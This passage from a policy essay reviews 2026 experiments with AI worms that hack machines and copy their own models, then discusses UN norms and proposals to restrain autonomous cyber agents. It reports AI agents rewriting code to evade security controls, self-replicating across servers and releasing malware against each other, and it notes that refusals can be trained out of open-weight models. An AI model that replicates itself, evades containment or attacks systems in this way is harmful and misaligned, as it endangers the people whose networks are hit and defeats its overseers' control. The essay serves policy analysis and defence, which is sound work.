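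Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to the published descriptions, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a newly announced flaw within days would leave owners much less time to install a patch than the two months they had before WannaCry.

In the main runs, the worm never had to run its model on the machines it took over, which is the step that matters most for a worm that supports itself. Instead, all the copies shared one pool of GPUs so that the researchers could run several trials at once. The researchers tested running the model on captured machines separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with one suitable machine.

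The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was attacking. The researchers therefore kept their containment rules in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. An operator who released such a worm outside the laboratory would have no such outer layer. Stuxnet's stop date and its check of the target were reliable partly because Stuxnet could not edit itself. An AI worm that rewrites its code to get past obstacles could in principle remove a spread limit its makers wrote into it.

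### Copying the whole model

A month earlier, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research had tested the step that Guan and colleagues handled separately. They gave an agent a server to attack. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain a login, copy a model's files to the server along with the software to run them, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

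| Model | Runs in which it refused | Working copy in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 77 of 124 | 19% |
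| Qwen3.5-35B, open-weight | 1 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, open-weight | 0 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 11 of 59 | 33% |

The best-known result is that Claude's success rate at installing a working model on the server rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. The researchers had Claude and GPT install Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, rather than copy themselves, because Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers, where the agent could not access their files. Hacking accounts for little of the rise, because Claude Opus 4 already took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs. It copied the model's files across in only eight runs and ended with a working model in two. Later Claude models were better at copying large files and getting unfamiliar software to run.

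The Qwen models copied themselves, and they are the ones a worm's maker could use. The largest Qwen model succeeded in only 7 percent of its runs if refusals count as failures. But refusals are a weak limit on spread, because Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and anyone who has an open-weight model's files can train it to stop refusing.

The researchers also let one of the smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B, spread through a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction at the start. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself and launched the copy, which did the same to the third machine through a different flaw, and so on to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test. This experiment came closest to a worm that runs entirely on captured machines. However, the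 model did not have to find its targets, because every copy looked for the same target name, and the researchers had set up each machine so that this name led to the next one.

### Television boxes

A worm like Palisade's can run only on machines with powerful GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether cheap home devices would work instead. The smallest model they reported succeeding got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. It had 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while leading commercial models may have trillions.

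They also bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each. No box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all fifteen (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 100-word answer takes more than five minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each machine it attacked. If an attack took 300 calls and each answer was 300 tokens long, the fifteen boxes would need more than two and a half days just to write the answers.

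To test spreading, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed a worm on one of them. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full cycle of finding the other machines, copying itself over and setting up a working model there. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models small enough to run on Android devices managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

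The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the limits that Zhou and Freeman stated. The imitation devices had an open port that needed no login, so the worm did not have to break in. They were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which ran on a separate server. The models small enough to fit on the devices could not spread.

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and a small worm that carries its own model could follow soon after. The estimate concerns only their test, in which nothing blocked access to the target machines, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 might still need a way past a password. Many cheap devices have poor security, though, and such a worm might improve as it spread.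 When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

Small models are also erratic. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap household computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial of such a small model proves little about larger ones. But an attacker who tells a small model which machines to spare would be relying on the same sort of instruction, which is much less dependable than a check in fixed code.

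### The dispute over realism

None of the experiments joined all the parts of an AI worm together.

| Experiment | Did it find its own targets? | Did it have to break in? | Did the model run on captured machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, by scanning one network | Yes | Only in a separate test |
| Air and colleagues | No, the researchers named the target | Yes, through one easy flaw per server | Yes, on machines with GPUs |
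| Zhou and Freeman | Yes, among eight machines | No, the machines needed no login | Partly; a larger model elsewhere directed the spread |

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed", according to Nolan. The researchers' own software launched the programs, which were instructed to spread, and the machines required no login. According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register made similar objections.

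The missing login seriously weakens the case that a household worm is imminent, and Zhou and Freeman had themselves called the result an upper bound on real-world success. This weakness does not apply to the other two experiments, where the agents had to find and use a flaw. The complaint about instructions is weaker, because anyone who releases a worm on purpose will tell it to spread.

Air and colleagues treat the possibility that an AI system will start copying itself on its own initiative as a separate threat. They cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests even as success on replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. A later experiment at Anthropic is less reassuring. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three copies of Claude that had to convert the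 same program into different programming languages. Because their goals conflicted, they released self-replicating malware against one another.

Other sceptical experts told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues answer that organisations which run AI models move files of this size all the time, and that capable models are getting smaller. In some runs the agent, without prompting, downloaded the model from the public site Hugging Face instead, so no large file passed between the two machines.

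Whether anyone would notice the worm copying its model depends on the victim. A 119-gigabyte transfer ought to stand out on an accounts department's server but would not in an AI company's data centre. For now, the worm needs to reach such data centres because they have the GPUs. The smaller models further weaken the objection that the transfer would be noticed, as does Guan and colleagues' arrangement, in which most infected machines never receive a model.

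The test networks also had nobody defending them. Guan and colleagues' worm did not conceal its activity and left recognisable traces, such as the same stolen passwords turning up on machine after machine. The researchers say they deliberately left out concealment to avoid building a usable weapon, and that an attacker could direct the same model to evade detection. The Russian spies that Anthropic caught in 2026 were already using agents for this purpose.

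The objection about weak targets is the hardest to answer. Guan and colleagues point out that the weaknesses they planted, which were known flaws, neglected updates and bad settings, are the ones most real attacks rely on. But they planted a weakness in every machine and allowed every machine to reach every other. A real network has weak machines scattered among sound ones and barriers between departments, and they acknowledge that they did not test the worm under those conditions. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have GPUs, can be reached from the internet and have a flaw the model can use. Nobody can settle this safely by experiment, because the only realistic test would be to release a worm.

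Together, the results suggest that someone could deliberately make an AI worm spread inside a poorly run corporate network, using models anyone can already download. There is much less evidence that an AI worm could cross the internet on its own or run on television boxes.

### A worm that takes weeks

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would double ten times in 30 days, producing about a thousand copies. After another 30 days there would be about a million, if the worm could find that many vulnerable machines.

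Real growth might be much slower. Even at the start, Guan and colleagues' worm added machines at a roughly constant pace instead of doubling at a steady rate. It took about five days to reach half the network, adding a little over three machines a day. At that pace it would reach about 100 machines in a month, not 1,000. The small network may be part of the reason, since copies spread more slowly when they keep reaching machines that other copies have already taken.

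Either pace is slow compared with the worms of 2017. At its early pace, WannaCry would have doubled ten times in half a day, and NotPetya disabled Maersk within about an hour, too quickly for anyone there to write a fix or hold a meeting. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. By then, the imagined outbreak would consist of about ten copies, which a competent team could find and disconnect.

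If defenders notice the worm only after a month, it is harder to contain. A worm that doubles every three days grows by about 26 percent a day, so they must remove about a fifth of all copies every day just to keep the number level. If they remove nine out of every ten copies in one coordinated effort on day thirty, about 100 survive, and ten days later there are 1,000 again.

Removing nine out of ten copies of a worm would be a remarkable success. The police operations against the PlugX worm fell far short of that, even though the worm obeyed a command to delete itself. An AI worm would not necessarily accept such a command or have a kill switch like WannaCry's. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned.

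The design has one weak point that older worms lacked. In the imaginary company, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU, and copies on those machines needed a model running somewhere else. A company usually knows where its few GPUs are. If defenders switched off the machines with GPUs and blocked connections to any outside the company, the other copies would remain but could not work out a new attack. This is one reason the television boxes matter, even though they are slow. If a worm could run its model on any fifteen cheap devices, defenders would no longer have a short list of machines to check first.

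A slow worm gives defenders time only if somebody is looking for it. WannaCry and NotPetya displayed ransom notes, which made infections obvious. If a worm did no damage until its operator triggered it, defenders could detect it only through unusual network traffic and heavy processor use. Stuxnet, for example, had been spreading for a year before an antivirus company reported it.

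## Written rules, from the UN norms of 2015 to proposals for autonomous tools

If a government released an AI worm, other states would need an agreed standard for condemning it. The closest they have in writing is a list of eleven voluntary norms from 2015. Experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, drew it up in closed meetings at the United Nations. They worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a sentence. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the result.

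### Eleven norms and no mention of worms

Under three of the eleven norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to wrong other countries by computer, should not damage critical infrastructure, and should not harm the official teams that deal with computer emergencies. The other eight concern good conduct more broadly, such as helping a country under attack, respecting human rights online, protecting supply chains and reporting software flaws. Kaminska and colleagues observe that some of the eleven restate duties that states already have in law.

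The norm on critical infrastructure matters most for worms. A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it, if the activity violates the state's obligations under international law. The norm loses much of its force through that last condition, since it seems to rule out only what the law already forbids. The word "intentionally" also weakens it. NotPetya's makers were attacking Ukraine and could have claimed that they never meant to stop work at a port in Mumbai. It is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to impairing a service, but an accused government would surely argue that it does.

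Interface's objection is that states have never agreed on what counts as critical infrastructure. Each government draws up its own list, and some keep theirs secret. German law counts only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so on a literal reading an attack that shut down a small German hospital might not breach the norm, even if patients died.

None of the eleven norms mentions worms, partly because the list protects certain things and discourages certain behaviour but bans no kind of tool. The supply-chain norm comes closest. It includes a call to stop malicious tools from proliferating, but proliferation here means tools passing from one owner to another rather than spreading on their own. The experts also wrote two years before WannaCry and NotPetya. They knew about Stuxnet, but a clause against worms would have been awkward for the United States, whose expert could have blocked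 it.

After 2017 some governments tried to get the subject into a UN text. In January 2020 Switzerland told a new working group, open to all UN members, that someone had recently used cyber tools "at random" and caused unintended harm. Two drafts of the group's report listed growing automation and autonomy as a specific concern. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported the passage. The Dutch gave the clearest reason, writing that such operations, once launched, are "outside the control of the initiators", so nobody can ensure that they will respect international law. The final report of March 2021 included only what every state accepted, so the chair moved the passage to a separate summary of unresolved points. Kaminska and colleagues do not identify who objected.

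### A permanent forum

A second working group, chaired by Singapore's UN ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, held eleven sessions and finished on 11 July 2025. Its members recognised malicious software as a threat and mentioned the need to keep AI systems safe and secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, lists an agreement to set up the UN's first permanent forum on cyber security as one of the main results.

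The forum, called the Global Mechanism, covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weak defences, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026). All members meet once a year, and two smaller groups discuss particular topics. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the smaller groups to meet on 7–11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the earlier, temporary groups reached agreement because their time was running out, and that the Global Mechanism, as a permanent body, will need another source of urgency.

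At the first full session, in July 2026, the large powers disagreed about whether to write any new rules. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, as namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the US delegate called a binding agreement "impossible" while some members were attacking others, and said the forum would succeed through existing consensus and not by "searching for gaps that do not exist". At another United Nations meeting that week, Kiribati's delegate asked states to put the eleven norms into practice before adding to them, because a small delegation cannot follow an endless list of topics.

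Many delegates mentioned AI, mostly as a way to make familiar attacks easier. Japan called malicious uses of AI an urgent challenge. Australia worried about convincing phishing messages and about AI that helps attackers choose targets for physical strikes. New Zealand wanted the forum to build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity and to leave wider questions of AI governance to other UN bodies. Greece came closest to discussing AI worms when it warned of "autonomous cyber tools", but it proposed no rule for them. The Netherlands said the growing use of agentic AI was speeding up threats. It called for the existing framework to be implemented properly and did not repeat its point from 2020 about tools that their makers cannot control.

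These delegates spoke on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Implementing the existing norms would not help much in such a case. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that cyber norms presume that actions come from human intent. A government whose agent did what OpenAI's models did could truthfully say that it had not acted "knowingly" or "intentionally", and the norms on infrastructure and on the use of territory depend on those two words.

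### The law on indiscriminate attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has a rule that fits worms much better. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and must not make indiscriminate attacks. The rule's main text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the rule to malware, treating a cyber weapon as indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. So a worm that its makers aimed perfectly at the start could still be unlawful if they had no means of limiting what it did afterwards.

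This rule binds states only in armed conflict, and it covers only "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence. Most state cyber operations take place in peacetime and break nothing physical. The Tallinn Manual does not count the destruction of data as an attack unless it leads to physical harm. France's armed forces ministry took a broader view in 2019, writing that an operation is an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily.

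Whether NotPetya broke the law of war depends largely on that choice. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017, so the law of war applied between them. Under the French reading, wiping the computers of Ukrainian banks and shops looks like an unlawful attack on civilians, while under the Tallinn reading it was probably not an attack. No government formally argued that NotPetya broke the law of war, and most of the other countries it reached were not at war with Russia.

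Some international law applies in peacetime, but it does not depend on whether a program spreads. According to the Tallinn Manual, a state violates another's sovereignty if its agent enters that country and uses a USB stick to put malware into a computer there. The mole at Natanz fits this description fairly well, and would have even if Stuxnet had never copied itself. States that have joined the Protocol must review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but Kaminska and colleagues cite legal research that found no such duty below the threshold of armed conflict.

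### A rule about design

Kaminska and colleagues want to extend the principle to peacetime as a voluntary norm. It would require states to design cyber operations that avoid "indiscriminately inflicting damage". The norm would apply to every state and cover destroyed data as well as physical harm. Before each launch, a state would review the operation's design. The review would focus on design because a worm selects its targets automatically, which leaves no later decision about its use for a lawyer to examine separately. A program that spread indiscriminately because of a coding error would breach the norm just as a reckless one would.

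Investigators would discover breaches by taking the malware apart, mainly to see whether it checks its target before running its payload. Entering thousands of networks at once, as NotPetya did through a tax program, would also count against the makers. NotPetya fails this test, but Stuxnet passes despite its 100,000 infections because the proposal does not treat spreading alone as a breach.

The norm has a large gap because it drops the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets. A wiper that destroyed one hospital's records and touched nothing else would comply with it. The paper also gives two versions of the norm that do not quite match. One prohibits indiscriminate damage, and the other, which is broader, prohibits any operation that does not aim its payload at a particular system. PlugX, which put a back door on whatever computer it reached, breaches the broader version but perhaps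 not the narrower one.

AI worms are harder to review. The review works only if the design settles in advance what the program will do, and the proposal describes repeating a full legal review after every software edit as impractical. The worm that Guan and colleagues built wrote new attack code for each machine. A reviewer could examine its instructions and containment rules but not the attacks it would later write. An investigator might recover only the code that one copy had written for one victim. In 2021, Kaminska and colleagues set autonomy aside because they thought the debate about AI in cyberattacks was relatively overhyped, since ordinary automation already served most attackers well enough.

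### Seven red flags

Interface instead starts with seven kinds of operation that should make a government respond. It calls these red flags and gives them equal weight.

| Red flag | Some of Interface's examples |
|---|---|
| Physical harm, injury or death | None that anyone has publicly and directly linked to an operation |
| Widespread psychological harm | Theft of the health records of 1.5 million citizens |
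| Intervening in domestic politics | Leaks of stolen documents to influence the US election of 2016 |
| Physical disruption or destruction | Power cuts for about 225,000 customers in Ukraine; Stuxnet |
| Prepositioning for civilian disruption | Intrusions into American energy and water systems; malware in Russia's power grid |
| Preparing the military battleground | Disabling Syrian radar before an airstrike |
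| Lacking or losing operational control | Three worms that spread worldwide; the web shells on Exchange servers |

Worms come under the red flag on operational control, which covers both organisational and technical control. A government lacks organisational control if its agencies work without oversight or if it leaves operations to contractors, criminals or universities that it does not supervise. Technical loss of control includes releasing self-spreading malware without effective safeguards "such as reliable kill switches", using AI-written code that nobody properly reviewed, and leaving behind access that others can exploit. As in the norm on design, intent makes no difference, so an agent that went beyond its orders would raise the flag.

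The guide is meant for both the planners of operations and the governments they target, but it binds neither. Interface hopes the red flags will become politically binding in effect if governments respond to breaches consistently, with measures ranging from public blame and sanctions to military force in extreme cases. It wants them to respond once technical evidence identifies the culprit with enough confidence, which is easiest when a worm has already done visible damage. Analysts may find that captured code lacks a kill switch, but nobody can confirm that a kill switch is reliable until someone has to use it.

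Much therefore depends on governments that have often responded slowly or not at all. Beijing is also unlikely to regard the guide as neutral, because Interface recruited most of its 38 advisers through a transatlantic network and had them concentrate on Chinese campaigns. But the guide counts Stuxnet and the malware in Russia's grid as breaches, which makes it harder to dismiss as aimed only at America's rivals.

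Interface's most aggressive suggestion is that if reconnaissance finds poorly controlled self-spreading malware on another state's systems, disabling those systems before the malware is released may be permissible. But a military agency might well store such malware on its own network, and Interface also treats operations that affect military targets as a red flag. The targeted state could hardly tell whether the attack was meant to prevent an accident or to start a war.

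### Permission, protected targets and a way to stop

Neither of these proposals deals with an agent that makes its own plans. Jam Kraprayoon and Shaun Ee address that case in an article for Just Security about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", a term from a 2026 report by their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Such an agent could run a complex attack for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The institute's researchers do not expect states to give up such useful agents, so they focus on the conditions for using them.

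Under one of their rules, states would commit not to deploy autonomous agents against hospitals, energy grids and other critical infrastructure, or against the systems that control nuclear weapons. This is stricter than the UN norm, which concerns damage. The researchers argue that the risk of losing control makes even an apparently limited deployment against such targets unjustifiable. The rule would also bar states from using an agent to keep a hidden foothold in a water utility, as American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing with more conventional methods.

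Another rule would require a president, minister or other senior official to authorise any high-risk offensive operation, based on a written assessment showing that the safeguards work and the operation is lawful. Legislators would supervise through classified briefings and budgets. The proposal is modelled on how the United States handles covert action, which already works in roughly this way.

Agents that could cause physical destruction or serious economic harm would also need a human override. The researchers suggest a hidden trigger that only the operator knows and a second AI inside the system that watches the first and destroys it if it behaves strangely. They want these mechanisms to err on the side of shutting down, even if some operations fail as a result.

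Outsiders who found an agent in a power grid might recognise it as one, but they could not see whether a minister had given written permission for it. Breaches of the permission rule would come out, if at all, through legislators, activity logs or whistleblowers, whom the researchers want governments to protect. This could work in a country where legislators and whistleblowers have some independence, but elsewhere nobody could check whether the government was following the rule.

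The researchers concede that the fail-safes are immature and may be the hardest part. An operator that sends a shutdown signal risks revealing itself. The trigger must work on a system built to avoid being shut down, and enemies must not be able to find and use it. The proposal also says that when agents are meant to destroy physical systems, a person should be watching at all times and able to step in. Yet the researchers expect states to send agents out with little or no contact, because contact makes them easier to detect. A government that followed the rule would have to give up some of the stealth that made the agent attractive.

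They also raise the possibility that, if the risk of losing control is high enough, an operation using such an agent may be indiscriminate in itself, whatever the agent's orders, and so unlawful in war. For damage that nobody foresaw, they suggest that states consider strict liability, under which a state answers for the harm its agent does, however careful the state was. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, similarly recommends international norms on liability for automated cyber operations. Under strict liability, a state could not excuse itself by saying that its agent had exceeded its instructions, but the victim would still have to prove whose agent it was.

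### Keeping agents out of more hands

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think a ban would fail. They expect military agents to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives a government leverage over its rivals. Some states might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if their leaders were dead or cut off. Unlike a drone, which stops when it runs out of fuel, software that escapes its operators can keep copying itself, and defenders may never be sure they have found every copy.

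They ask governments not to leak hacking tools in ways that could help others build such agents, and not to hand the agents to proxies, even to hide their own involvement. They also ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing relevant models or code. The rest of their advice is about defence, such as dividing networks into compartments and keeping manual controls and paper records for when computers fail. A country can do all of this without anyone else's agreement.

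A leak is public, but the person or group responsible may remain unknown. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. A handover to a proxy would probably be discovered only when the proxy used the agent, and by then the proxy could have passed it to someone else.

Dubber and Lazar argue against a ban because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot prove what it holds without revealing its exploits, which would make the exploits useless. They add that code spreads more easily than uranium, and that the most risk-tolerant criminals and rogue states would ignore a ban while defenders might relax. These arguments are strong against banning possession but weaker against banning release, because anyone can find a worm loose on the internet without inspecting an arsenal. Their rule against arming proxies is also at least as hard to verify as the ban they reject.

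It may be late for non-proliferation. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone could rebuild such an agent from a model's files alone. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a model anyone could download, and they credited its success to the software around the model. If they are right, that software is the part most worth guarding, but far more people can write it than can train a model.

### Calls for new norms, and the official reply

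Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon made the broadest case for new rules in Foreign Affairs in April 2026. They argue that a trade-off used to limit even the most capable and aggressive countries, and that agents may remove it. Agents can already do in minutes what takes experts hours. In the near future, they could lie dormant across critical sectors and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, the two want governments to develop technical defences, stronger institutions and new international norms before the chance to act has passed.

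The essay calls for norms in general, and the institute's report proposes more specific ones. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that anyone could police them. If agents are as hard to detect as Rosen and Kraprayoon expect, a country might not learn that a rival had planted one until its data disappeared. The political objection is the one the American delegate made at the UN three months later, that states should carry out what they have already agreed to.

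As of early December 2026, no government has publicly adopted or endorsed any of these proposals or any other rule specifically for self-spreading or autonomous hacking tools. The 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French initiative that many governments support, comes fairly close. Its signatories condemn peacetime activity that causes "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm", but they set no standard for how a state should build its own tools.

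After NotPetya, Tom Bossert of the Trump White House went further, saying that "any malware that propagates recklessly, without bounds" violates every standard of proportionality and discrimination, as quoted by Kaminska and colleagues. The US government never made this a policy. His wording would also have left room for a worm like Stuxnet, which had some bounds.

Worms are not high on the UN's agenda either. At the July session, delegates from Germany and South Korea suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure as the first topics for the thematic group on security challenges. China objected to letting the chair choose topics by how much support they had, so even a popular proposal about worms could stall.

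The United States has used its legal powers to restrict other people's access to AI models. In July 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which in effect disabled both models for every customer. The directive did not restrict what American agencies could do with their own AI agents.

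## Which reasons for restraint apply to self-spreading AI

No written rule in force covers AI worms, so any restraint would have to come from the reasons states already have for not releasing destructive worms. Those reasons all depend on what worms can do and what they cost to make, and AI changes both.

### Blowback

The worms that Russia released after NotPetya stayed small partly because they ran out of ways to spread. Olympic Destroyer could spread only to machines that accepted its stolen passwords, and HermeticWizard had little more than a short list of passwords to guess. An AI worm whose passwords fail can look for an unpatched program or an insecure setting instead, so the same barriers would be less likely to stop it. Dubber and Lazar add that copies in many countries could replace one another, so seizing one machine would achieve little. A state that released such a worm would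 have trouble keeping it out of its own hospitals.

Fixed code can select targets well only if its makers know the target in advance. Stuxnet's makers needed a mole and a working replica of the plant. An AI agent could read the documents on a machine it entered and work out whether it was in a Ukrainian ministry or a Danish shipping company. It could also study what the machine was connected to before copying itself further. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025), a Georgetown University researcher's survey of arguments, raises the possibility that an AI agent would be more restrained than a traditional worm.

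But better judgement helps only if the operator wants to spare bystanders, and NotPetya's makers left out even a simple check of language or time zone. Agents also make mistakes, and even one that correctly spared bystanders 99 times in 100 would damage about 100 of their machines if its worm reached 10,000. Makers can test a fixed check beforehand, but agents are less predictable, as Anthropic found when one version of Claude recognised that its target was real and carried on.

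Programmers could try to build a fixed limit into an agent, such as the encryption that kept the spyware Gauss's payload locked on every machine except its target. A limit of this kind would not contain an AI worm with administrator control, because the worm could do harm without a payload, for example by deleting files with the computer's own commands.

For now, most states have more reason to fear blowback from an AI worm than from a conventional one. The fear should be greatest in countries with many data centres, because the models that can run such a worm need powerful chips. North Korea has less to fear, as it did in 2017, because few of its computers face the internet. If AI agents learn to judge their surroundings reliably, the fear will weaken everywhere. Worms would also become more useful, since a government that trusted its worm to stay in one country could use it for purposes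 that now seem too risky.

### Scarce exploits

Halstead and Righetti base their argument about elite exploits partly on prices. Brokers who resell such exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA very roughly $180,000 to $910,000 in staff time, depending on whether one person or five worked on it for a year. Developing such exploits has since become harder, and it would now probably take a chain of three or four to do what EternalBlue did alone.

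A state usually gets more from such a tool by spying with it for years than by using it up in a worm within days. The leaked NSA exploits were an exception because they were free and Microsoft had already patched the flaws, so a state lost very little by using them in a worm.

To estimate what would happen if AI made elite exploits common, Halstead and Righetti asked 21 experts and forecasters to imagine a test showing that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, make an elite exploit in three months. In this scenario, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 at 41 percent, three and a half times the estimate for a world where AI stopped improving. The median forecaster put it at 15 percent, three times the corresponding estimate.

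Participants also estimated the expected damage from all destructive worms in a year. The median rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among forecasters, which Halstead and Righetti summarize as roughly three to five times the risk. They consider the starting figures implausibly high, because major destructive worms since 2009 have cost about $1 billion a year on average, so the multiple deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

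In mid-2025, the median forecaster expected AI to reach the imagined level around 2030, and the median expert about two years later. Both dates now look too late. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times with the same flaws.

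Mythos also wrote an exploit that took full control of machines running FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, without a password or any action by a user. It met every condition for an elite exploit except reach, because too few machines run FreeBSD. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Halstead and Righetti, whose evidence ends in mid-2026, think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model with the same ability and no safeguards would reach the level they described.

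If AI made exploits easier to produce, the effect would differ between strong and weak states. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that the strongest states can already make an elite exploit at 95 percent, against 33 percent for states such as North Korea and Iran. AI might therefore give the weaker states an ability they probably lack. For the stronger states, it would mainly make an exploit used in a worm easier to replace. Lohn points out that attackers who can make tools when they need them no longer have to keep a stock.

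AI also helps defenders find flaws, which could make attacks more or less likely. Software makers could fix more flaws before releasing a product, and Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping six to twelve months after a capable model becomes available. They think the danger is greatest in the weeks between the release of a patch and its installation. Mythos produced its first exploit for a newly disclosed Windows flaw 31 minutes after the patch came out. Faster patching also makes a secret exploit less valuable to a spy, who can no longer count on using it for five years. An agency that expects to lose an exploit next month has less reason to save it. The Exchange hackers, for example, broke into every server they could when they expected a patch.

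An AI worm might not need elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti's estimate excludes worms that rewrite themselves and worms that combine many weaker exploits. The worm that Guan and colleagues built spread through old flaws, neglected updates and bad settings, none of which an intelligence agency is saving. Such a worm would probably spread more slowly than WannaCry, but releasing it would use up almost nothing a spy agency values. The reason for restraint that AI seems to weaken most is that scarce tools have better uses.

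### Exposure and retaliation

Open-weight models weaken the kind of evidence, such as familiar tools and habits, that tied WannaCry to North Korea. Lohn observes that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write an attack script, the script will do little to show which group used it. An AI could also imitate another group's style, which would make forgeries like the one in Olympic Destroyer easier. Running a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer, and a worm that does its computing on captured machines relies less on rented servers that investigators could trace.

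Other evidence would remain, such as motives, the ownership of attack infrastructure and the communications of leaders and commanders, all of which Lohn mentions. The point of release can also be a clue, as when NotPetya started in Ukrainian tax software. An AI worm might leave a fuller trail than older worms did. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and investigators who captured such notes might be able to use them to trace the worm back towards its origin. AI could also help investigators search large amounts of evidence faster. Lohn thinks this could matter because attribution now takes months or years, by which time public anger may have faded.

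The number of suspects may matter more than any of these clues. In 2017 few organisations could have built NotPetya, so investigators began with a short list. If thousands of people could build something like it, a guilty government's denial would be easier to believe. Victims would also be more likely to accuse the wrong country, as American officials did over Solar Sunrise.

AI therefore probably weakens the fear of exposure. It's unclear how much that fear restrained states anyway, since no American team in Schneider's early war games retaliated for a cyberattack, even when the culprit was known. But retaliation for an AI worm might be harsher. Lohn suggests that people may recoil from an attack directed by an AI, and that many modest attacks could together provoke a military response that none would have provoked alone.

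### "The agent did it"

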